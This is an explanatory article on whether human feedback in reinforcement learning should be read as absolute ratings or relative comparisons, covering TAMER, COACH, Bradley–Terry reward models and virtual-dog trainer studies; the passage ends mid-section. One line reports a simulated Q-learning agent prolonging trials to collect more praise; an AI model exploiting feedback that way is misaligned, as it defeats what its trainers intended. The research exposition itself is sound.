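# Absolute ratings versus relative comparisons as the signal for learning human values

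## What makes feedback absolute or relative

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people teach a machine by judging what it does. Researchers have used this method on robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. People usually either score a single behaviour or look at several and say which is better. Choosing between behaviours is a relative judgement. A score looks absolute but is often relative too, because the person who gave it may have been making a comparison without recording it.

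A rating depends on its reference point, which is whatever the judge compares the behaviour with, such as recent habits, another option, an expectation, or a labelled point on a scale. For example, a dog trainer might give a slow, slightly crooked sit 8 out of 10 in week one and 3 out of 10 in week four. In week one the dog wandered off half the times it heard the command, so a slow sit was an improvement. By week four it often sat immediately and straight, so the same sit was a lapse. The trainer compared both sits with the dog's recent habits, which had changed. If the trainer had used an exam sheet that read "5: sits within three seconds", both sits would have received the same mark.

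### The judge's reference point and the learner's

If the dog is replaced by a program that adjusts its behaviour after each score, the program's designer has to decide what an 8 or a 3 means in the update, the arithmetic that changes the behaviour. Under an absolute reading, a score means the same thing whenever the person gives it and whatever it is about. The 8 for a slow sit in week one and the 3 for a slow sit in week four are then conflicting measurements of one thing, and a program that averages them will rate the sit at 5.5. Under a relative reading, a score indicates only how much better or worse the behaviour was than some reference. The two scores no longer conflict, because a slow sit was better than the reference in week one and worse than it in week four.

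The words "absolute" and "relative" can describe either what the person judged against or what the learner's update assumes the person judged against. These are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because they share the same words.

| | The update takes feedback as a fixed quantity | The update takes feedback as a difference from a reference point |
|---|---|---|
| The judge used a fixed standard | Match. A marker grades essays by a written rubric, and the program learns to predict the grade. | Mismatch. Code passes its tests or fails them, and the program takes a pass to mean "better than my usual output". |
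| The judge compared, with earlier behaviour or another item | Mismatch. The trainer gives 8, then 3, and the program records both as what a slow sit is worth. | Match. A reader picks the better of two answers, and the program learns only the gap between them. |

Ji and Chen (2025) describe a case of the bottom-left mismatch in video games. Their paper, *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had watched agents learn three games and scored them continuously from −1 to 1. They argue that evaluators reward exploratory wandering early on but score the same wandering lower once they expect the agent to head for its goal. An earlier system, GUIDE, had trained a single predictor on all of a person's scores, which assumed that the person's standard stayed the same. Ji and Chen instead divided the scores into windows of ten, about five seconds of play, and compared scores only within a window.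 Each window yields 45 pairs, and they count a gap smaller than 5 per cent of the scale as a tie. This moved the existing scores from the left column of the table to the right without requiring any new judgments.

The top-right cell includes the method in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which trains language models on single answers labelled "good" or "bad". Its loss function, the quantity that training reduces, draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people perceive gains and losses relative to a reference point. Labellers aren't asked for their reference point. The method assumes that they judge an answer relative to all the answers the model might give, and it estimates that reference from how far the model has moved, on average, from its starting version. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same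 loss for computer code. When a label records whether a program ran correctly, the standard is about as fixed as a standard can be, but the loss still treats the label as relative to a reference point.

This need not do harm. In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs. A mismatch means that the method assumes something false about the judge, and whether this harms learning depends on how the update uses that assumption.

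An algorithm that treats feedback as relative can still misinterpret a judge who compares, because the two may use different reference points. DPO compares the preferred answer with the one rejected answer, while KTO compares an answer with the whole distribution of the model's outputs. Neither matches a trainer who compares the model's current behaviour with its behaviour last week.

### Why the format does not settle it

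The form a judge fills in doesn't reliably show what reference point they used. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual dog using a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing" at zero, to praise and treats. Although this scale was well suited to absolute scoring, people who had just watched the dog behave badly tended to score a mediocre step above zero, while people who had watched it behave tolerably or well tended to score the same step below zero. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent because it changes with how the learner has been behaving.

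Comparisons can also look like absolute ratings. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common form on which 1 means that answer A is much better than answer B, 3 means a tie and 5 means that B is much better. The response is stored as a whole number from 1 to 5, as a star rating would be, but it records a comparison. KTO's "good" and "bad" labels can also come from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues made many of theirs by splitting pairs, labelling the winner good and the loser bad. Even feedback on one item can be openly comparative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes "inter-temporal" feedback, in which a person watches a single recording and marks where the agent makes progress towards its goal and where it slips back.

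A choice between two items is relative by construction. The judge may well have measured each item against a private standard first, but the record shows only which one the judge chose. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a rating generally depends on the learner's current behaviour as an implicit baseline, whereas a pair has an explicit baseline that the experimenter can choose. They cite MacGlashan and colleagues for the claim about ratings, so their survey is not independent evidence for it. The claim about pairs follows from the format.

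The feedback format also does not determine the training method. Training is pointwise when it uses one item at a time and pairwise when it uses two together, and developers who have numerical ratings often turn them into pairs. One group trained on preference pairs made from ratings that the language model GPT-4 had assigned to answers. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing in such cases as an algorithmic choice that the raw feedback does not determine.

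### Policy, value and advantage

A policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which a learner chooses what to do. The dog's policy in week one, on hearing "sit", was a slow sit half the time and wandering off the other half. A reward is the number a learner receives after acting, and standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most of it. Two further quantities are forecasts of reward. The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the total reward the learner can expect from there on if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same forecast on the condition that it first takes action a. The gap between the two is the advantage:

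A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. Suppose a quick, straight sit is worth 10, a slow one 6 and wandering off 0. If nothing that happens afterward matters, these numbers are also the action values.

| | What the dog does on "sit" | V | Q of a slow sit | Advantage of a slow sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | half slow sits, half wandering off | ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 | 6 | +3 |
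| Week four | half prompt sits, half slow sits | ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 | 6 | −2 |

The slow sit is worth 6 throughout, but its advantage goes from positive to negative because the dog improved. A trainer who uses 5 to mean "about what this dog usually does" and adds the advantage would rate the sit 8 in week one and 3 in week four. This also explains why a trainer may stop praising a sit that has not gotten worse. If the dog gave a slow sit every time, V would be 6 and the advantage would be zero.

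MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) proposed the advantage as a model of human trainers' feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change rewards during training, also argues that this feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward, because trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence. Its evidence for this is the 2017 study, and it does not extend the claim to other signals.

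TAMER and COACH are both algorithms that learn from live human scores. TAMER treats the scores as absolute. It takes each one as a sample of how good an action is, keeps a running estimate, and picks the action with the highest estimate. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, treats the scores as relative. It takes each one as an advantage, so a positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. The difference matters for unlearning, which here means becoming less likely to do something after being rewarded for it. For example, a TAMER-trained robot that had learned to stay put drove off after mild praise for staying.

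A baseline, which is easily confused with the judge's reference point, is a number that a learning algorithm subtracts from a reward before using it. Lambert explains that in the simplest versions it is the average reward of the current batch or a moving average. The baseline makes updates less noisy. In standard methods that adjust a policy's probabilities directly, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that it does not depend on the action. This is because the probabilities must sum to one, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average. An algorithm may subtract a baseline from scores that the trainer has already given relative to a reference point, and the data will not show whether the trainer did so.

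### From choices to scores

Asking a person to judge every action a learner takes would be slow and expensive. Developers instead train a reward model, a model that learns from a limited stock of human judgements to give a score to new behaviour. If the judgements are choices, something has to turn them into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each item i a score rᵢ and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

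P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so judges should pick the first answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the reward model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

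Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. The formula depends only on the gap, so no number of choices can determine whether a reward model's scores should be around 1 or around 11. Lee and colleagues point out that the added constant can even differ between prompts without changing any predicted preference. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the Bradley–Terry loss, which constrains only differences between scores, with the squared-error loss used for ratings, which ties each score to a target. If the target is 7, a prediction of 7 has a squared error of 0, while a prediction of 17 has a squared error of 100. Leaving the constant undetermined is a problem when someone needs to know whether the better of two answers is any good.

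What a rating tells us depends on its scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, although the zero is arbitrary. Lambert defines the five-point Likert scale as a set of ordered categories, which appears to make it ordinal. Averaging or subtracting Likert ratings assumes that the steps are equal, which the scale does not guarantee.

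### How judgements reach a trained model

The pattern for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The OpenAI team trained a reward model on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The comparisons left the zero point of the scores open, so the team set it by hand, shifting all scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged 0. In the last stage, the policy update, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO shifted the language model towards answers that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

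On this route, the signal moves from the relative column of the first table to the absolute column and back. People make comparisons, the reward model produces a score that looks absolute, and PPO turns that score into an advantage, which is relative, by subtracting its estimate of the value.

In Lambert's account of practice in 2026, developers still use these stages but add others. They first train the model to imitate good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Some methods, such as DPO, skip the reward model and update the policy directly from preference pairs. Other language models now supply many of the preferences, though the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive asset, and outsiders do not know the proportions of human and model data. Teams also prefer to collect comparisons on answers from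 the model they are training or a closely related one. The model's current behaviour therefore influences even an explicit choice by shaping the options, and the answer a labeller chooses is often just the better of those shown, when both can be wrong.

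## How a reward can weaken the behaviour it follows

Nobody had punished the TAMER-trained robot that drove off after mild praise for staying, and nothing in its program had broken. Its departure follows from an argument whose steps all look harmless:

1. As the learner improves, the teacher's standard rises, and the same behaviour earns a smaller score than before.
2. The learner puts every score on one fixed scale, regardless of when the teacher gave it.
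3. A later, smaller reward therefore pulls down the learner's stored estimate of how good the behaviour is.
4. The estimate drops below the one for a competing action.
5. The learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it stops doing what the teacher has just rewarded.

The claim that standards rise is about people, so it needs evidence, and the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues provides some. The other steps describe a program, so anyone can check them by working through its update. The behaviour can weaken even if the teacher's standard doesn't rise. A teacher who is tired of pressing the button, or who considers the lesson learned, also gives smaller scores, and these have the same effect on the program.

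### Predicting the trainer's score

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for people who can judge a behaviour but may be unable to program or perform it. In standard reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the learner has to work out which of many past actions that was. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes most of this problem, because the trainer has already thought about an action's long-term effects and scores it within a moment. The learner can then treat the score as a label on what it has just done, and learn to predict the score this person would give to an action in a given situation.

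At each time step, the program checks whether the trainer has given a score. If so, it compares the score with its own prediction and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (score − old estimate)

The agent predicts a score for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. If the trainer gives no score, the agent skips the update, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped training. When actions come faster than a person can react, the agent spreads each score over the actions taken in the last fraction of a second.

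A TAMER learner never tries an action at random, and Knox and Stone found that it didn't need to. It discovers new behaviour when the trainer keeps punishing an action, because its estimate for that action falls below its estimate for another, which it then tries instead. Faint praise can make it unlearn a behaviour in the same way, by lowering the estimate until another action's is higher.

Knox and Stone also thought that trainers would probably expect more for the same score as the learner improved, though they had not tested this. They called the trainer's scoring a "moving target" and chose learning methods that keep adjusting as scores come in. These methods update the estimate for an action when it is scored, but the estimates for actions the learner has stopped taking still reflect an older, more generous standard.

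The difference in age between estimates matters because TAMER needs only their order to be right. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that a changing standard should do no harm if TAMER can keep up with it. Suppose a trainer scores by advantage and the robot always stays. Staying then earns about 0, but moving would earn less than 0, so up-to-date estimates would still rank staying higher. But a learner that updates only the estimate for the action it takes will often compare a new estimate for staying with an old one for moving, which can put them in the wrong order.

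In practice TAMER often worked. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone's implementation of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Earlier methods that learned a comparable scoring function had later lost more than half of their peak performance, where data existed. Knox and Stone reported that TAMER did not, based on one author's own training sessions. Most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. Because TAMER does not change without feedback, their agents kept playing with a fixed policy and never received the late, weak praise that causes unlearning.

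*Deep TAMER* (2017), a version of TAMER that uses a neural network, is another case where an absolute reading did well. Nine trainers each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. By the end, all nine agents could match or beat their trainers' scores. Fifteen minutes may be too short for the trainers' standards to change much, or the actions' scores may have shrunk without changing the order of the actions.

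### The robot that drove off

MacGlashan and colleagues fitted a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a camera and gave it five actions (move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, do nothing). It chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a games controller to send +1, +4 or −1, and quick repeated presses added up to a larger score.

In the unlearning scenario, the trainer wanted the robot to stay whenever it could see a pink ball, and to drive forward when it could see only a cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and rewarded staying with many rapid presses of the reward button, then showed it the cylinder alone and rewarded driving forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer then pressed the button once, and the robot drove forward.

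For example, suppose the stored estimates with both objects in view are 5 for staying and 3 for moving, and the step size is 0.6.

| Event | Estimate for staying | Estimate for moving | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects come into view | 5 | 3 | stays |
| Trainer gives +1 for staying | 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6 | 3 | moves |
| Trainer gives −1 for moving | 2.6 | 3 + 0.6 × (−1 − 3) = 0.6 | stays |
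| Trainer gives +1 for staying | 2.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 2.6) = 1.64 | 0.6 | stays |

TAMER strengthens a behaviour when the reward is above the score it predicted and weakens it when the reward is below that score, even if the reward is positive. The program predicted 5 for staying and received 1, so the reward weakened staying, as a punishment would. If the trainer had given no feedback, the program would have skipped the update and the robot would have continued to stay.

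The cylinder is essential to the scenario, because it supplies a rival. With the ball alone in view, staying could have fallen from 5 to 2.6 and remained the best option. In general, a score h for the current action hands control to a rival at once if

h < E − (E − R) / step size

where E is the estimate for the current action and R is the rival's. With the numbers above, the threshold is 5 − 2/0.6, or about 1.67. A smaller step size delays the switch without preventing it. At 0.2, repeated scores of +1 take the estimate for staying to 4.2, 3.56, 3.05 and 2.64, so the fourth mild reward does what a single one did at 0.6. Scores of 3 or more would never do it.

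The last two rows of the table show that the damage can be limited. Once the trainer has punished the robot for moving, both estimates reflect the current standard, and further scores of +1 move the estimate for staying towards 1, which is still above 0.6. But the robot has made an unwanted drive, and the trainer has had to repeat a lesson. Punishing the robot for driving forward with both objects in view may also lower its estimate for driving forward when it sees only the cylinder, even though the trainer wants it to drive forward then. This can happen because the estimates depend on features of the camera image that different scenes share.

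The controller also contributes to the problem because it counts five quick presses as one score of 5. If the program had recorded them as five scores of 1, its estimate would have settled near 1, and a single later press would have confirmed it. A trainer who presses repeatedly may be expressing confidence or urgency, but the program treats the number of presses as a measure of how good the behaviour was.

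MacGlashan and colleagues constructed the scenario to illustrate the problem, so it shows that a real robot can unlearn in this way but not how often that happens in ordinary training. They write that TAMER "consistently" unlearns in the scenario, but they do not say how many times they ran it.

The surrounding case study is also qualitative, and one of the co-authors was the trainer. TAMER learned three simpler behaviours, such as following the ball, but in every case it tended to forget earlier lessons after new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. When the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, it forgot part of the ball lesson after learning about the cylinder and drifted off course. MacGlashan and colleagues believe the cause was the same, that new scores in similar scenes shifted old estimates, but they did not isolate it. In all these tasks the trainer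 deliberately reduced praise for behaviour the robot had already mastered, which suits COACH but not TAMER.

### Letting the sign of the score decide

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH has no critic of its own and uses the person's score in its place. After action a in situation s receives a score f, the update is

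Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α is the step size. ∇π(s,a) gives the direction in which to change θ to raise this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s,a) stops common actions from gaining merely because they receive scores more often.

The formula does not store an expected score. A score of +5 for staying makes staying more likely, and a later +1 increases the likelihood again, but by less. A score of 0 does not change the policy, so the trainer can stop giving feedback without causing the policy to forget what it has learned.

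The update also has a mathematical justification. If the scores average Q(s,a) − v(s), where v is any quantity that does not depend on the action, the update moves the policy, on average, towards more total reward. Setting v to V, the value of the situation, gives the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues favoured the advantage as a model of human scores because it reproduces three habits that behaviour analysts teach to animal trainers. The dog whose prompt sit was worth 10, slow sit 6 and wandering off 0 can illustrate how each habit follows from the advantage.

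- **Diminishing returns**: the trainer praises a good action less as it becomes routine. If the dog sits promptly with probability p and otherwise wanders off, V is 10p and the advantage of a prompt sit is 10 × (1 − p). That is 5 when the dog does it half the time, 1 at 90% and 0 when it never fails.
- **Differential feedback**: the trainer gives more for a bigger improvement. For a dog that nearly always wanders off, a slow sit has an advantage of about +6 and a prompt one about +10.
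- **Policy shaping**: the trainer rewards a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishes it afterwards, as with the slow sit whose advantage fell from +3 to −2 once the dog had improved.

These habits have practical uses. With diminishing returns, the trainer does less work and doesn't have to announce that training is over. Differential feedback shows the learner what matters most, and policy shaping gives it a direction to improve in when it is still far from the goal. TAMER can use differential feedback, which varies the size of scores, but the other two habits conflict with its fixed scale.

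The model is plausible because the advantage matches good training practice, but this does not show that people calculate anything like Q − V. To calculate it exactly, a trainer would need to know how likely the learner is to take each action, which the trainer can only guess from what the learner does. MacGlashan and colleagues left open how far such guesses differ from the learner's real policy.

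On the robot, COACH applied each score to events six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also kept eligibility traces, running records of recent actions that fade with age, so that one score could credit a sequence of actions. For scores of +1 and −1, the record faded by 5% per step, which halves it in a little under half a second. For +4, it faded by 0.01% per step, which halves it in almost four minutes. With the long trace, the trainer could lure the robot to the cylinder with a ball and then reward the whole journey with a single +4.

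COACH learned all five of the study's behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER failed on the two that the trainer built from parts. One of these failures came from TAMER's lack of a long trace, not from unlearning. Without a long trace, a reward could not reinforce the journey the robot had made while following the lure.

### Simulated trainers and proofs

MacGlashan and colleagues used a simulation so that they could control what the trainer meant by a score. An agent had to cross an 8 by 5 grid while avoiding a row of forbidden cells. They tested three learning algorithms with each of three kinds of simulated feedback, and ran each combination 99 times. The algorithms were TAMER, COACH and Q-learning, a standard method that tries to maximise the sum of all future scores.

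| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task**: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden cell, otherwise 0 | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Did poorly when scores credited only the last action, reasonably when they reached further back |
| **Action**: the same, with +1 for each correct move | Failed, because it prolonged the trial to collect more praise | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
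| **Improvement**: the advantage under the current policy | Mostly floundered, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved in 100 attempts | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), drew that lesson and added that the kind of feedback may change with the task, the trainer and the instructions. It suggested building learners that either handle every kind or infer which kind a trainer is giving. The 29% figure is the clearest numerical evidence in this literature against reading feedback as an absolute rating. It does not describe every run, though, since TAMER's median performance became comparable to COACH's after about ten attempts.

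It is also unclear whether the simulation tested the mechanism seen on the robot, where small rewards lowered estimates that larger ones had raised. The update printed for TAMER in this experiment adds the step size times the score to the estimate without subtracting the old estimate, so a positive score can never lower an estimate. With the experiment's step size of 0.2, a +1 would raise an estimate of 5 to 5.2. If the code followed this rule, the 29% of failures cannot have come from the robot's mechanism and would have come from totals built up at different stages of learning. The formula may be a misprint, but if the code used it, the simulation supports only the general claim about mismatched feedback, not this particular mechanism.

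Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of each algorithm and 150 attempts per run. TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback, while Q-learning coped with it. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that TAMER had done well with such feedback in other experiments, and wrote that nobody knows precisely how TAMER responds to it.

Shah and colleagues mainly contributed proofs about COACH. The word "convergent" in its name means that its policy eventually settles, but they showed that it can settle on a poor one. Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, and the original COACH ignores this discount. In an example with five situations, going left yields a total reward of about 14 if later rewards count almost fully, while going right yields about 10 immediately. Left is the better choice when γ is above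 0.6 and right is better when it is below, but COACH acts as if γ were 1 and always goes left.

Episodic COACH, their corrected version, weights the update at step t by γᵗ and does not let its record of past actions fade within an attempt. They proved that it converges for three types of score: the immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target, and the advantage. The proof for the advantage uses the fact that a policy's advantages average zero in every situation, so scores for later actions add nothing, on average, to the credit of an earlier one. The proofs assume that the simulated trainer scores consistently by the chosen rule, and they show convergence only to a local optimum or a saddle point (where the update vanishes although the policy could still improve).

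### Subtracting a baseline brings the problem back

COACH avoids weakening rewarded actions because it uses the trainer's zero as the dividing line between strengthening and weakening an action. Adjusting probabilities directly, without keeping a table of estimates, is not enough to prevent the problem. Methods that adjust probabilities in this way, known as policy-gradient methods, usually subtract a learned baseline from the score first. If past rewards for staying have produced a baseline of 5, a new +1 becomes 1 − 5 = −4, and the update makes staying less likely, so on that step the learner weakens a rewarded action just as TAMER does.

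The standard defence is that the baseline cancels out on average. For a baseline b that does not depend on the chosen action, its total contribution, weighted by how often the learner takes each action, is

Σₐ π(s,a) × b × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a) = b × ∇ Σₐ π(s,a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities cancel, leaving the change in their sum, which is always zero.

Suppose the robot stays with probability 0.9 and moves with probability 0.1, and the trainer gives 1 for staying and 0 for moving. With the usual way of turning preferences into probabilities, and ignoring the step size, the preference for staying changes by the adjusted score times 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the robot stays, and by the adjusted score times −0.9 when it moves.

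| The robot | Probability | Score minus baseline | Change in the preference for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays | 0.9 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 |
| moves | 0.1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −0.9 × (−5) = +4.5 |

The expected change is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 4.5 = +0.09, the same as it would be without the baseline (0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09). Staying becomes more likely on average, but nine updates out of ten make it less likely, and the tenth is large enough to outweigh them.

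That tenth update happens only if the robot moves. In a session of ten steps, there is about a 35% chance that it never does, in which case the preference for staying ends up weaker than before. The imbalance grows as the behaviour becomes more reliable. If the robot stays 99% of the time, each reward for staying lowers the preference by 0.04, and a rare move raises it by 4.95. The average change is still positive, but the correction comes only about once in a hundred steps, and a positive average is little help if a single wrong move can send the robot down a staircase.

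The correction also requires the learner to count a 0 for moving as a score. TAMER skips zeros because they may mean the trainer has looked away. A policy-gradient learner that also skipped them would lose the +4.5, and its expected change would be 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.36. Praise for staying would then make staying less likely on average as well as on single steps.

Always choosing the most probable action, known as greedy selection, removes the correction altogether. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with Deep COACH, their neural-network version of COACH. They acknowledged that the theory calls for random sampling, but found that an agent mixing its actions at random was too hard for a trainer to follow. Deep COACH avoids the problem because it subtracts no baseline. If it subtracted a fixed 5, with a step size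 of 0.1, a robot that started with a 90% probability of staying would receive 14 rewards of +1 for staying and then move.

A baseline that adapts quickly does much less damage. If it closes 60% of the gap after each score, the shortfalls are 4, 1.6, 0.64 and so on, and add up to less than 7. The probability of staying then falls from 90% to just under 89% and levels off. The harm comes from combining a baseline that stays high long after generous scores with a learner that rarely tries anything else. The group-average baselines common in language-model training rely on the same cancellation.

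### Later versions and tests

Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER in the video game Minecraft, with two of Deep COACH's designers as the trainers. When the task was to walk to a gold block, both algorithms learned to reach it reliably within a few attempts. When the task was to patrol the edge of a room, which was harder, both sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH almost always recovered after a few more updates, but in some runs Deep TAMER's forgetting became irreversible. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five runs of the walking task and three of the patrol, and the trainers knew how the algorithms worked. The researchers left a study with ordinary users to future work.

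Their experiments also exposed a weakness in the relative approach. The original COACH occasionally repeated one action so confidently that feedback could not change its behaviour. Arumugam and colleagues suspected that this happened because the agent had to map complex images to so few actions. Deep COACH counters this by constantly pushing the action probabilities to be more even, which keeps the agent responsive but also prevents its preference for a good action from becoming very strong.

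Deep COACH also stores old scores and reuses them. It corrects for changes in how often the policy would take the scored action, but not for changes in what the score meant. A score given relative to the agent's usual behaviour goes out of date as that behaviour changes. If a +1 meant "better than your usual" when the agent was clumsy, the program may apply it again after the agent has improved, when the trainer would give −1 for the same action. Arumugam and colleagues saw temporary lapses after updates from stored experience, although they attributed these to ordinary forgetting in neural networks.

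*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) tested another threat, wrong feedback. It used a small set of clean examples to help filter the scores, and it learned even when 40% of the scores were noisy. The same filter helped Deep TAMER at 30% noise. That kind of noise does not change over time, but a trainer's standard can rise. The newer scores then disagree with the older ones, though each set is consistent, and a filter that looks for errors could discard either set. The experiments did not test this, and a study with human subjects was planned but not yet done.

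The closest later test with real people is the *Pref-GUIDE* study by Ji and Chen, which reused recordings of 50 adults from *GUIDE* (2024). These adults had no training in the games or the algorithms, so they represent ordinary users much better than the designers of COACH do. Ji and Chen searched one evaluator's recordings for pairs of nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart, and found that the evaluator had often given the two clips very different scores. They then continued training each agent without its human, using either the predictor from *GUIDE*, which was fitted to pooled scores, or a model trained on comparisons within five-second windows.

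For the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, the windowed comparisons beat the pooled scores in all three games. Removing the windows and comparing scores across the whole session made performance noticeably worse, which suggests the gain came partly from keeping old and new scores apart, not just from using pairs. But with all 50 evaluators, the windowed method did slightly worse than the pooled one in a treasure-hunting game. Ji and Chen attribute this to noisy feedback from individuals. Combining the models of many evaluators by vote restored the advantage.

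These results support the premise that pooling scores from different times harms learning. They do not directly show unlearning, because Ji and Chen measured game performance long after the humans had left, not whether an action became less likely just after someone rewarded it. A study could settle whether unlearning occurs by recording an untrained trainer's score and the action's probability immediately before and after the update. The broader question of how the speed at which rewards adapt affects the learner's stability was still unresolved in August 2026, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares twelve families of methods, including interactive human shaping.

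## Do human teachers score against a moving standard?

The unlearning argument assumes that people give the same behaviour a lower score once the learner has improved. Experiments with virtual dogs largely support this. People's scores for a dog's current behaviour depend on its past behaviour, and their praise for a step the dog has mastered shrinks over time. But the praise shrinks slowly and stays well above zero, which neither a fixed standard nor a pure measure of improvement predicts.

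### The same step after three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted route.

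Each person then watched three walks and scored every step on the slider from −50 to 50. The dog was scripted to behave as its label suggested on the first two walks and to take the alright route on the third, whatever its label. The first step of the third walk was the same for everyone, so only the dog's history differed.

| First two walks | Mean score for the step | Median | Standard deviation |
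|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The bad group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). The alright and good groups did not differ reliably from each other.

The alright group's result doesn't fit well with the idea that people score improvement. The dog did exactly what it had done twice before, so it had not improved and the step's advantage was zero, yet people gave it −18.3. If anything, they punished it more harshly than people did in the group whose dog had got worse. One plausible reason is that the step was still wrong, since the task was to take the fastest route, and the dog had ignored two rounds of correction. In the bad group, people may have forgiven the detour because the dog had at last kept off the green. On this reading, teachers judge a step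 against both the goal and the dog's history.

The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that the bad group's feedback was positive. MacGlashan and colleagues used a one-sided test to show that the feedback was positive, which gave p < 0.05. A two-sided test on the same statistic gives p of about 0.09. About half the group gave 24 or more, so the other half must have averaged below zero. People therefore disagreed about whether the detour deserved praise. The paper does not report the number of participants.

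Each person saw only one history, so the experiment compares different people's standards and does not track how one person's standard changes as a dog improves. The labels themselves may also have had an effect, because someone who hears that a dog is "good" may expect more of it before it moves. Finally, the experiment tested feedback on a mediocre step, whereas unlearning requires weaker praise for a correct step.

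### Praise for a mastered step

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) measured how praise for correct steps changes over time. In its path-following task, a virtual dog must get from the bottom-left corner of a 3-by-3 grid to a house in the top-right corner while avoiding a garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route is two steps up and then two steps right. People scored every step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1).

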